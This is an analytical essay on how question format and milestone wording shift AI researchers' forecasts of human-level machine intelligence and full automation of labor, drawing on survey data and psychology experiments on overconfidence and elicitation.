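As long as nobody knows which format is more accurate, averaging their dates limits the possible error. If either format's date is right, 2047 is off by seven or ten years, while picking the wrong format's date means being off by 17. Adamczewski accepts averaging, arguing that a survey has to be aggregated to be useful and that researchers always combine things that differ in some ways. He also worries that publishing results separately lets readers choose whichever number suits them. He makes that point about the tasks and occupations questions, but it applies equally to question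 formats.

Averaging also has drawbacks, the most serious being that it hides the uncertainty due to question format. Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence interval around the combined curve, which is narrow because the sample is large. The interval reflects how much the curve would move with a different set of respondents, but not the much larger shift if everyone had been asked in only one format. Adamczewski's charts instead show the middle half of individual curves, but these come from both formats, so some of the apparent disagreement among experts is a product of the questions. He concedes that a purist might say expert opinion on this subject is unstable, or not even defined.

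People who cite the survey's date usually leave out the question format. Sarma and colleagues, for example, call 2047 a "median estimate", although it is the point where an average of 1,714 curves crosses 50%. They warn about framing effects in general but do not say that this date conceals one.

The survey includes a third way to estimate the date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extended that pace into the future. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 17 years from the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities. But the calculation assumes a steady pace, while 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had sped up and only 17% said it had slowed down. Allowing for that would make the date earlier. HLMI also requires human-level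 performance in every area, including the slowest, which would make the date later. Because the size of both corrections is unknown, the 19-year projection can't settle which half's forecast to believe.

Reporting the formats side by side would also make some of this processing unnecessary. Adamczewski explains that one reason to fit curves is that answers in years and answers in probabilities cannot be averaged directly. Within a single format, the raw medians are enough for the years or probabilities that the organisers asked about. The organisers would still need curves to compare rounds in the fixed-years format, because "within 20 years" means a different calendar year in each round.

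The two approaches are compatible. A combined date is reasonable for someone who can use only one number, and the journal article does give the 17-year and 34-year figures in a short section on framing effects. But the abstract and charts, where most readers look, show only forecasts that combine both formats. Adding "2040 if asked for a year, 2057 if asked for a probability" after 2047 would take one line.

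## All tasks or all occupations: how the wording of the milestone moves the date

In the surveys, the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is about four times as wide as the gap between the two question formats. Grace and colleagues randomly asked some respondents about tasks and others about occupations. In 2023 the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

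The task question is about HLMI, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question is about FAOL, which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", that is, when machines could do any job better and at lower cost than people. The FAOL definition refers to machines built "to carry out the task", where the "task" is a whole occupation, so the two milestones cannot have been meant to differ much.

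| Survey | 10% chance, all tasks | 10% chance, all occupations | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one big task, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Survey respondents instead put FAOL 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023.

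Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising and say they do not know its cause. Unlike the gap between the formats, it need not be a framing effect, because the two groups may have had different events in mind. That could have happened in at least four ways.

### Is a job more than its tasks?

The word "task" may suggest something small and well specified. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, with experienced workers judging the results. By late 2025 the models succeeded on more than 70% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. On current trends, they will reach success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a minimally sufficient quality.

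Someone who pictures tasks like these could expect machines to do them soon and still think that whole jobs will take much longer. If a job consists of 20 tasks and a machine gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. But the HLMI definition covers *every* task, and requires machines to do them better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who expected HLMI soon because typical tasks looked easy were not forecasting HLMI as defined.

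In the 2023 forecasts, two single occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, reach a 50% chance of automation later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines outperform people at every task. Surgery is made of tasks, so a machine that meets this definition should already be a better surgeon. This suggests that the mismatch between task and occupation forecasts appears even for individual jobs, before anyone has to consider all occupations at once.

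Asking about occupations does not always produce a distant date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also used the name HLMI, but defined it as machines that match a typical human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The comparison isn't clean, because "most" and "typical" are easier to meet than "all" and "better", and the survey had different participants and ran in 2012 and 2013. Still, the result makes it less likely that mentioning jobs is enough by itself to push forecasts past 2100.

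A variant of this explanation appears only in the January 2024 preprint of the 2023 survey, where Grace and colleagues suggest that people may have taken occupations, but not tasks, to include physical work. They based this on testing the questions, when Grace had people take the survey while explaining aloud what they thought each question meant.

The survey data do not fit the dexterity explanation very well. Before the FAOL question, respondents wrote down an existing job they thought would be among the last to be automatable. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, sport and media (39). If dexterity were the main obstacle, one would expect plumbers and electricians near the top of that list. Healthcare, which includes surgeons, is the only one of the five categories where dexterity plainly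 matters.

### Only one group assumed that science would go on

The HLMI question told respondents to suppose that nothing would seriously set back scientific work, and the FAOL question did not. So the occupation forecasts could be later because they include the risk of a catastrophe that halts research.

It would take an enormous risk to produce a gap this large. Suppose a forecaster has a constant hazard h for full human-level performance and puts her even chance 24 years away, as in the combined HLMI forecast. That makes h about 2.9% a year. Suppose she also sees a constant hazard d of a disruption that ends AI progress for good. The probability that AI gets there by year t, before any such disruption, is

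F(t) = h/(h + d) · (1 − e^(−(h + d)t)).

For this to reach 50% only after 93 years, as the FAOL forecast does, d also has to be about 2.9% a year. She would have to believe that a permanent end to scientific progress is as likely as HLMI in any given year and has an even chance of happening by 2047.

Respondents showed no such pessimism elsewhere. Their median probability that AI advances will ever cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5%, though that figure excludes wars and other disasters.

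The explanation also fails at the early end of the curve. In this model, the disruption moves the date of a 10% chance only from 3.6 years to 3.9. In the survey, that date is ten years later for occupations than for tasks. A few respondents may have had a disruption in mind, but that can't account for much of the gap.

### Naming the last job first

People who got the FAOL question first forecast the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and forecast that too, before forecasting the automation of all occupations.

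This order could matter a great deal, because machines can't do everything until they can do the hardest thing. Respondents who have just named the hardest job and dated it know that their next answer should be no earlier. Someone who reads "every task" without doing this first may think of ordinary tasks and forget the exceptions. If this explanation is right, the occupation answers are more careful, and the HLMI forecasts are earlier than respondents would give if they considered the hardest tasks.

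The changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this account. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The 50% point came 32 years closer for the last job and 38 years closer for FAOL, but only 12 years closer for HLMI, and it did not move for truck driving. FAOL answers seem to follow the answers about the last job, as expected if people work out one from the other. However, distant dates can also shift by more years simply because they are distant, and the estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 5 to 59 years for the shift in the last job.

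The survey cannot isolate the effect of the order, because everyone who got the FAOL question also got the questions about specific jobs. A direct test would need four groups, one for each combination of wording (tasks or occupations) and whether respondents are asked to name the hardest case. The organisers already assign questions at random, so the main drawback would be fewer respondents in each group.

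### Feasible or adopted?

Both definitions included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption". The preprint raises the possibility that respondents ignored this instruction when forecasting for occupations. "Full automation of labour" sounds like an economy without workers, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a machine.

The mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it in print. They write that the survey's FAOL estimate requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's instruction. They also attach the older definition, about most professions, to the survey's HLMI question. Language models drafted most of their report, so this is weak evidence of how a person would read the question, but the human researchers who reviewed the text did not catch the mistake.

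Still, adoption would explain only part of a 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came 20 to 40 years after the first adoption. Even respondents who expected AI able to do any job to spread as slowly as electric motors did would have put FAOL only 20 to 40 years after HLMI.

Of the four explanations, the narrow reading of "task" and the effect of naming the last job look the strongest. They also support each other, since both make the HLMI question seem easier than it is. No one has tested either directly.

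### The formats almost agree about occupations

The raw medians from the 2023 survey, which Adamczewski tabulates, show how format and wording combine.

| Question | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
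| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

For occupations, the fixed-probabilities half reached a 10% chance after 40 years and the fixed-years half after 50, a quarter longer. For tasks, the fixed-years half took twice as long as the other half to reach 10%. Changing the milestone from tasks to occupations moved the 10% point later by 35 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 40 years in the fixed-years format.

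This suggests that the format changes some forecasts by a larger factor than others, and that wording can matter far more than format. Perhaps people who have just thought about particular jobs hold firmer views, which the format affects less. But this can't fully explain the result, because the same respondents also forecast the retail salesperson's job, where the formats produced very different forecasts.

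One comparison is too little to go on, for several reasons:

- The near-agreement depends on comparing dates. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities medians gives about 23% at 50 years, where the fixed-years half said 10%. Measured in probabilities, the formats are still far apart.
- The halves meet at the edge of both scales. For one half, 10% was the lowest probability on the form, and for the other, 50 years was the most distant date. The 2019 survey hinted that an answer can depend on whether a box comes first or last.
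- In 2016 the two halves shared the 50-year date, and they did not agree. The fixed-probabilities median was 10% and the fixed-years median 3%.
- The fixed-years median never gets above 10%, so the formats cannot be compared at 50% without extrapolating.

That last problem also affects the published date. The 50% point for FAOL was 93 years away, but half of the respondents answered no questions about dates more than 50 years away, so their forecasts beyond that point come from the fitted curves.

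Averaging also raises the early part of the curve for FAOL, as it does for HLMI. The published forecast gives FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, 14 years after the survey, but the median respondent in either format put a 10% chance at least 40 years away. Among respondents asked about fixed years, the mean chance within 20 years was 12% and the median was 2%.

### Which date people cite

The abstract of the 2023 survey paper gives both dates. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint, and seven reported a forecast for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the task date, and one gave both.

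Seven articles are a small sample, and their authors may have had decent reasons to focus on HLMI, which resembles what most people mean by AGI and drew more than twice as many responses. Still, a reader of those six articles would learn that researchers expect human-level AI around the middle of this century, but not that a random subset of the same researchers expected a nearly identical milestone in the next century.

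To keep readers from picking the date they prefer, Adamczewski pools the answers, with equal weight for tasks and occupations, into one forecast that reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Pooling works if the questions describe the same event, but if respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not the date of either one. Giving both dates with their definitions takes one more sentence and avoids having to decide whether the events are the same.

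### A named capability can still be a moving target

A forecast tied to a capability is not necessarily more stable than one tied to a year, because expectations can change while the capability stays the same. The definition of FAOL did not change between rounds, but its 50% date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023. The HLMI date moved by one year and then by 13.

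Small samples explain some of this, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, but the shape of the curve explains more. Adamczewski found that individual FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% or 100%, so their average rises very slowly. When he reran the organisers' method, the FAOL curve took 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, while the HLMI curve took 16. At those rates, adding five percentage points to everyone's answer would bring the FAOL date forward by about ten years and the HLMI date by about three.

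Forecasts can also use the same name for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI", defined there as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Leaving out physical tasks explains only some of the 17 years between that date and 2047, because the participants are a different group with generally shorter timelines. Someone who saw only the label would think the two dates were conflicting answers to the same question. A rule that takes effect when AI reaches a named capability is ambiguous in the same way unless it also specifies a test for that capability.

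## Laboratory experiments on asking for a probability or for a value

Nobody can yet check which half of the 2023 survey's respondents forecast HLMI more accurately, those who named years or those who named probabilities. Psychologists avoid this problem by asking about quantities whose true values they can look up, such as the population of Burma. They ask some people for a range of values and others for a probability, then count how often each group is right.

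In most of these experiments, people who gave probabilities judged their own uncertainty better than people who gave values. This supports the fixed-years format only weakly, because none of the experiments involved AI or forecasts decades ahead. The experiments are more useful as a source of explanations for the gap. Each explanation implies where on the curve the gap should be wide or narrow, which can be checked against the survey answers.

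### Producing a range or judging one

You can ask a banker for a range that next year's interest rate will probably fall in, or you can name a range and ask how likely the rate is to fall in it. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) use this example in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* to introduce an experiment with 40 undergraduates on the populations of 188 countries.

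Twenty of the students produced ranges. For each country shown, they gave the smallest range they were 50%, 75% or 100% certain contained its population, and each student did this 120 times. The other 20 students judged those ranges. Each saw the ranges from one student in the first group and estimated the probability, in steps of 10%, that the population fell inside each one.

Overconfidence was the average stated probability minus the share of ranges that contained the true population. A well-calibrated person scores zero because, for example, three-quarters of the ranges she rates as 75% likely to contain the truth do contain it. The students who judged ranges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, and the students who produced them were significantly more overconfident (p = 0.004). In earlier studies, only about 40% of the ranges that people called 100% certain contained the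 true value.

The students who had judged ranges then produced their own for the same countries, and their overconfidence rose to about the level of the first group (p = 0.002 for the rise). The same people expressed different amounts of certainty about the same countries depending on the question. This is stronger evidence than the AI surveys offer, since each survey respondent sees only one format.

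Earlier experiments, including one that Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson published in 1999, had found that overconfidence depends on the format. But they had compared ranges, which have two ends, with questions about one end, such as whether Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants. Hansson and colleagues ruled out the number of ends as the cause of the difference by using identical ranges for both groups. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two more experiments of this kind, in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged ranges instead of producing them.

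The 10 points that remained in the 2003 experiment may come from shared knowledge. A student who recalls the same few countries as the person who produced a range will find that range too convincing. A surveyor who asks about dates 10, 20 and 50 years away avoids this problem, because those dates are not anyone's best guess, though respondents may still read them as hints.

### One range or two separate ends

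In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents name one year for 10% and another for 90%, which gives an 80% range without asking for one directly. Experiments suggest that asking for each end separately reduces overconfidence. Soll and Klayman (2004) found more overconfidence among people asked for a single 80% range than among people asked for two ends, each with 90% confidence. According to *The Effect of Confidence Interval Construction on Judgment Accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman suggested that people draw on more evidence when they have to think about each end.

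In an essay on whether people are as overconfident as psychologists believe, Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author compare two ways of asking for an 80% range. The ranges contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave a single range and 57% of the time when they gave each end separately, which is closer to 80% but still well short of it.

If people's errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth 57% of the time is about 62% of the width it should be, and one that contains it 39% of the time is about 40%. The 40% figure matches Soll and Klayman's estimate of how narrow ranges sometimes were. They also found that people were much less overconfident when choosing between two answers, and that the size of the bias varied considerably with the topic and between men and women.

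The same correction can be applied to the 2023 survey, where the fixed-probabilities medians were 5, 20 and 50 years. Suppose the middle answer is right but the spread around it is 62% as wide as it should be, with distances measured as ratios because HLMI cannot arrive before today. The corrected 10% and 90% points are then about 2 and 88 years. The 90% point moves towards the answers of the fixed-years half, who gave only a 50% chance within 40 years, but the 10% point moves away from them, because they gave a 10% chance only at ten years. Narrow ranges can therefore explain the gap only at the late end.

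### Why a few examples give a narrow range

Hansson and colleagues think that people answer both kinds of question by recalling a few examples. A student asked about Burma's population might remember the populations of four other Asian countries. She judges how likely a given range is to be right by counting how many of the four fall inside it, and she produces a range of her own from the spread of the four. Her only mistake is to treat the four countries as if they represented all of Asia.

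The count is right on average, because a random sample contains the right proportion on average. The spread is too small, because a few examples rarely include the extremes. Suppose the student gives the smallest and largest of n examples as her 100% range. If Burma's population is as random a draw as the others, it is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 gaps around them: below the smallest, between two neighbours, or above the largest. Of these gaps, n − 1 lie inside her range, so the chance that it contains the truth is

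(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With three examples, the range contains the truth 50% of the time, which is also what Hansson and colleagues found when they simulated the process on the country data. It would take 19 examples to reach 90%. People who relied on two or three examples would get the 40% found in earlier studies.

The forecaster with the 5% hazard could fall into the same trap. Suppose she imagines four ways that AI might develop, each drawn fairly from her own beliefs, and reads her answers off those four. Using the same method of reading percentiles as the simulation, her average answers would be:

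| Chance of HLMI | Year on her real curve | Average answer from four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 7.0 years |
| 50% | 13.9 years | 16.7 years |
| 90% | 46 years | 35.7 years |

In the fixed-years format, she would count how many of the four scenarios reach HLMI within ten years. Her answer could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, but the average over many such forecasters would be the correct 39%. In the fixed-probabilities format, a survey of people like her would show later dates for 10% and earlier dates for 90%.

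### Knowing that you don't know

A lack of examples is only one possible cause. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between variation in the world and gaps in a person's knowledge. For example, commuting times in Philadelphia vary between workers, and a person can also be wrong about the typical commute, so a good forecast has to allow for both.

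Participants in three experiments divided probability among ranges, for example by giving the chance that a randomly chosen worker commutes for 20 to 30 minutes. Because the census records the real distribution, the researchers could check separately how participants accounted for the variation among workers and for their own ignorance of it. The forecasts were about as spread out as the real commuting times, with no extra spread to allow for that ignorance. Participants knew they were ignorant but did not know how to express this in their probabilities.

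Alpert and Raiffa, early researchers quoted by Soll and colleagues, already faced this problem and pleaded with their subjects to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" The 2023 results suggest that people do admit how little they know, contrary to the premise of that plea, so telling respondents to be humble may not help much.

This problem should be severe in forecasts of HLMI. A person can look up how long other workers commute or how long other start-ups survived, but there is no record of past HLMI dates. In Soll and colleagues' terms, the question resembles asking what year Mozart was born, where nearly all the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The people in their experiments were also giving probabilities, so the probability format reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

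Expertise may not reduce overconfidence either. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but the ranges were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. Hansson and colleagues had expected experts to do better because they have more examples to draw on. If AI researchers resemble the IT professionals, their middle dates for HLMI may be better than other people's while their 10% and 90% dates are still too close together.

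### Comparing bets instead of naming numbers

The difference between the formats shrinks when people don't have to come up with numbers unaided. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector that covers a known share of it. A person chooses between betting that the wheel will land on the colour and betting that an unknown quantity is below some value.

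In the fixed-probability version, the sector stays the same size while the value changes until the person finds the two bets equally attractive. In the fixed-value version, the value stays the same and the size of the sector changes. The two versions correspond to the survey's two formats, with years as the values.

The fixed-value version was slightly but consistently better on accuracy, precision and whether a person's answers always rose with the value. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. The margin was small here but large for ranges, which suggests that much of the trouble starts when people have to invent the ends of a range. Surveyors could use this method by asking people whether they would rather bet on HLMI by 2045 or on the wheel, although the wheel would pay out about two decades earlier.

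Researchers can also ask people for a whole probability distribution at once. Soll and colleagues use a method called SPIES, in which the researcher divides all possible answers into ranges and the respondent gives a probability for each. Haran, Moore and Morewedge introduced the method in 2010 and found that it produced better-calibrated answers than asking for a single range with a fixed probability.

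For HLMI, the ranges could be decades, with a last one for "after 2100 or never". The probabilities would have to add up to 100%, so respondents would be right to divide 100% among the ranges. AI Impacts noticed in 2022 that some did this with cumulative dates, where it is a mistake. However, people may spread probability over whatever ranges they see. If so, a surveyor who splits the next ten years into five ranges will get earlier forecasts than one who offers a single range for the whole decade.

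### How long for this much, or how much in this long

The experiments on populations and commutes show how people handle uncertainty, but not time. Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011) tested time directly in *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*. Earlier research had found that people underestimate how long large tasks take and often overestimate small ones. When Halkjelsvik and colleagues instead asked how much work fits into a given time, the pattern reversed.

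Fradera (2011), in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed*, reports that some students estimated how long it would take to read 2 pages or 32 pages, while others estimated how many pages they would read in 3 minutes or 48 minutes. When the question fixed the number of pages, the estimates implied a higher reading speed for the long text. When it fixed the time, they implied a higher speed for the short period. Halkjelsvik and colleagues attribute both results to a single tendency to underestimate large amounts and overestimate small ones, whether the amounts are pages or minutes.

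For example, a hypothetical reader actually takes a minute and a half per page, or 0.67 pages a minute. Her estimates are accurate for 8 pages and 12 minutes. Each time the true amount doubles, her estimate grows by a factor of only 1.74, and each time the true amount halves, her estimate shrinks by the same factor.

| Question | Her estimate | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|
| How long for 2 pages? | 4 minutes | 0.5 pages a minute |
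| How long for 32 pages? | 36 minutes | 0.9 pages a minute |
| How many pages in 3 minutes? | 2.6 pages | 0.9 pages a minute |
| How many pages in 48 minutes? | 24 pages | 0.5 pages a minute |

She sounds optimistic about the long text and pessimistic about the long period, although the 32 pages would take her exactly 48 minutes.

The results were less consistent with professionals. Halkjelsvik and colleagues showed 94 IT professionals a real past software project, divided into ten pieces of work, and asked about a hypothetical developer. The effect appeared only when the question fixed the time, with the professionals expecting more work per hour in 20 hours than in 100. When the question fixed the amount of work, the implied productivity was about the same for two pieces as for five. The professionals also expected the work to go faster than it had in the real project.

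The closest match among AI questions is asking how capable AI will be by a given date and, separately, when it will reach a given level. If people estimate AI progress the way they estimate pages, they will expect too little progress by distant dates and name dates that are too early for distant capabilities. They will also expect too much progress by near dates and name dates that are too late for nearby capabilities.

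The link to a probability of HLMI is looser, because a probability isn't an amount of work. But a respondent might well estimate that probability by imagining how far AI will get in 40 years and comparing that with the definition of HLMI. If she underestimates how much AI can progress in 40 years, her probability will be too low. Someone who has to name the year may instead underestimate how many years HLMI will take, and answer too early.

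### Years that act as hints

A number in the question can also shift the answer towards it. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik compared "How much effort is required to complete X?" with "How much can be completed in Y work-hours?" in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*. Software professionals who got the second question gave much lower effort estimates for the same work. After two further studies, they classed the effect as a kind of anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little.

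A fixed-years question shows respondents three numbers of years, while a fixed-probabilities question shows none. Anchoring on those numbers would explain why machine-learning researchers gave much higher ten-year probabilities for narrow tasks in 2019, when ten years was the last date offered instead of the first. The researchers may have taken the offered dates as a guide to what experts consider early and late.

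Anchoring explains the HLMI answers badly, however. The 2023 survey offered 10, 20 and 40 years. If the fixed-years half had taken the middle date as the surveyor's idea of an even chance, their answers would have moved towards 50% at 20 years, which was the other half's forecast. Their median was 30%. In 2016, the other half put the even chance at 40 years, the last date offered. Anyone who read the last date as "late" should have given it well over 50%, but the median was again 30%. Anchoring on the dates should have made the fixed-years forecasts earlier, but they were later than the other half's.

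### Three months or six

In the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, where volunteers forecast world events, ordinary forecasters gave nearly the same probability to an event happening within three months as within six, but the top forecasters did not. If the hazard is constant, an event with a 20% chance of happening within three months has a 36% chance of happening within six. A forecaster who answers about 20% to both questions has judged how plausible the event is and paid little attention to the time allowed.

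This neglect of the time window can distort only date-anchored questions, because in the other format respondents give the time as their answer. It would make the fixed-years curve too flat, with probabilities that are too high for short periods and too low for long ones.

The survey medians show little sign that respondents neglected the length of the period. Respondents asked about fixed years gave a median probability of 10% within 10 years. A constant hazard would then imply 19% within 20 years and 34% within 40, but their medians were higher, at 30% and 50%. They may have taken length into account because each of them saw all three periods side by side, which makes the difference hard to overlook.

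A single question about a fixed date gives no such reminder. An official who asks only how likely HLMI is within five years might get much the same number by asking about ten. The official could guard against this by asking about both and being somewhat suspicious of a forecaster who gives the same answer twice and can't explain why.

### Fifty-fifty and other favourite numbers

People's probabilities also drift towards the middle of the scale. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities* (2025) attributes such distortions to noise in how the brain represents probabilities. On this account, the brain makes its best estimate from an imprecise signal, and leans towards the values it expects. The way it encodes probabilities and the limits of the scale distort the estimate further. For example, an imprecise estimate of a 95% probability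 can be 30 points too low but only 5 points too high.

People may also answer 50% when they don't know. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to predict what AI researchers and the public would say about AI with subjective experience. Among those who had to predict a probability, three of the four median guesses were exactly 50% and the fourth was 40%. Individual guesses varied widely, though. When researchers guessed the views of other researchers, the middle half of their answers ranged from 20% to 60%.

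People also favour round numbers when they predict years. The median guesses of those who had to predict a year were 2035, 2040, 2049.5 and 2050. The HLMI medians of 5, 20 and 50 years and of 10%, 30% and 50% are also round numbers. Rounding has no consistent direction, so it cannot create a gap between question formats, but it can make one look neater than it is. The exact doubling of the 10% and 50% dates in 2023 is probably partly due to people's preference for 5, 10, 20 and 40.

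### Where the gap should appear

Narrow ranges, shrunken amounts, neglect of the time window and a pull towards 50% all lead to the same prediction. The fixed-years half should be more optimistic where probabilities are low, and the fixed-probabilities half should be more optimistic where they are high, so the two curves should cross at around 50%.

The table shows whether this holds in the survey medians. Each figure is the probability from the fixed-probabilities half minus the probability from the fixed-years half for the same date, in percentage points. Where the two halves had no date in common, the figure uses straight-line interpolation.

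| Milestone | Early | Around the even chance | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the four explanations predict | below 0 | about 0 | above 0 |
| AI with subjective experience, researchers, 2024 | −7 (2034) | no date asked | +20 (2100) |
| Truck driver's job, 2016 | no date asked | 0 (10 years) | +15 (20 years) |
| AI researcher's job, 2016 | no date asked | +40 (50 years) | no date asked |
| HLMI, 2016 | no date asked | +20 (40 years) | no date asked |
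| HLMI, 2023 | +13 (10 years) | +20 (20 years) | +27 (40 years) |

Subjective experience and truck driving fit well, as do many of the narrow tasks from 2016. For those narrow tasks, people who named years usually put the 90% point only five or ten years after the 50% point. With a constant hazard, a probability that reaches 50% after 10 years does not reach 90% until 33 years, so either they expected progress to speed up or their ranges were too narrow.

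The HLMI forecasts do not fit the prediction. The gap widens along the curve, as predicted, but it is already 13 points at the start and 20 points where it should be zero. It looks like a shift of 20 points along the whole curve, with 7 points subtracted at the start and 7 added at the end.

A modest pull towards 50% would produce the twist. Suppose respondents report only 70% of the log-odds they believe. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%. The other half's 23%, 50% and 77% would then become 30%, 50% and 70%. The fixed-years half answered 10%, 30% and 50%, exactly 20 points lower each time. The 70% was chosen to fit, and narrow ranges would explain the twist about as well, but none of the four explanations accounts for the remaining 20 points.

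In the laboratory, people estimated their own uncertainty better when they judged the probability of given values. Most of the HLMI gap, however, is about where the middle of the curve should be. A person can give ranges that are much too narrow around a good central guess, and in the experiment with experts the narrower ranges were better centred. The better calibration of probability answers is therefore a weak reason to prefer 2057 to 2040.

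### A possible source of the shift

Soll and colleagues' work on ignorance suggests one explanation, although they did not test it on dates. A commuting time could be longer or shorter than someone expects, but uncertainty about HLMI is lopsided, because HLMI cannot arrive before today and might take centuries or never come. People asked for a year may picture AI progressing roughly as they expect and date the result, while people asked for a probability can lower it to allow for the chance that their picture is wrong.

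If the subtraction is a constant share, each probability on the fixed-years curve will be the same fraction of the corresponding one on the fixed-probabilities curve. If that share is 35%, representing the chance that HLMI comes far later than anyone pictured, or never, the fixed-probabilities half's 23%, 50% and 77% become 15%, 33% and 50%. The fixed-years medians were 10%, 30% and 50%. This is a closer fit than any of the other explanations gives, and it uses only one adjustable number, but three rounded medians are easy to fit.

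The survey on subjective experience allows a rough independent check of this explanation. The public's median chance of "never" was 25%. People who named years expected a 90% chance by 2075, and reducing that by a quarter gives about 68%. People who gave probabilities said 60% for 2100. These figures for later dates are fairly close, but the explanation fails for 2034, for which the people who gave probabilities were the more optimistic half.

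This explanation also fits the answers about individual jobs poorly. In 2016, the fixed-years half gave the same probability as the other half for truck driving at ten years, but only a fifth of the other half's probability for the AI researcher's job at 50 years. More doubt about the harder job makes sense. But the fixed-years half gave three-fifths of the other half's probability for HLMI, which includes AI research and every other job. For the explanation to hold, people would have to be surer that machines will do every job than that they will do AI research. The dates given in the surveys contain the same contradiction, so it may come from the wording of the milestones rather than the question format.

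Surveyors could test this idea cheaply by splitting the fixed-probabilities question in two, asking whether HLMI will ever arrive and, if so, when. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for AGI. If the curve that combines the two answers matches the fixed-years answers, the shift comes from doubt that HLMI will ever arrive, which the original question leaves out.

Varying the dates would also test whether they act as hints. Half of the fixed-years group could see 5, 10 and 20 years and the other half 20, 40 and 80, so both would give a probability for 20 years. If the offered dates don't matter, the two halves will give similar probabilities. If the half that sees 20 years as the last date gives a much higher probability than the half that sees it as the first, then the published fixed-years curve, and any average that includes it, depends partly on which dates the surveyor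 chose.

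## An expert panel asked both ways in 2026

Each respondent to the AI researcher surveys saw only one question format, so the organisers could compare groups but not one person's answers to both formats. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put both kinds of question to a single panel. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 and is due to run for three years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and members of the public answer the same questions.

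The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two of its questions were about the longest 80% time horizon of any AI model. The date-anchored question was what the record would be at the end of 2026, and the milestone-anchored question was when the record would reach eight hours.

### About three hours by December, eight hours by 2030

The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Comparing the answers takes an assumption about how fast it will grow. The simplest is that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. If H is the horizon t months after 20 April and D is the doubling time in months, then

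H(t) = 1.5 · 2^(t/D).

The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, 8.4 months after the survey opened. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5), or about 1.18 doublings, so each doubling takes 7.1 months. At that rate, eight hours would come another 1.23 doublings later, or nearly nine months, in September 2027. The median expert's answer to the other question was 2030.

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Eight hours at that pace | Year given for eight hours | Doubling time needed after 2026 |
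|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | 2030 | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | 2028 | 10–20 months |
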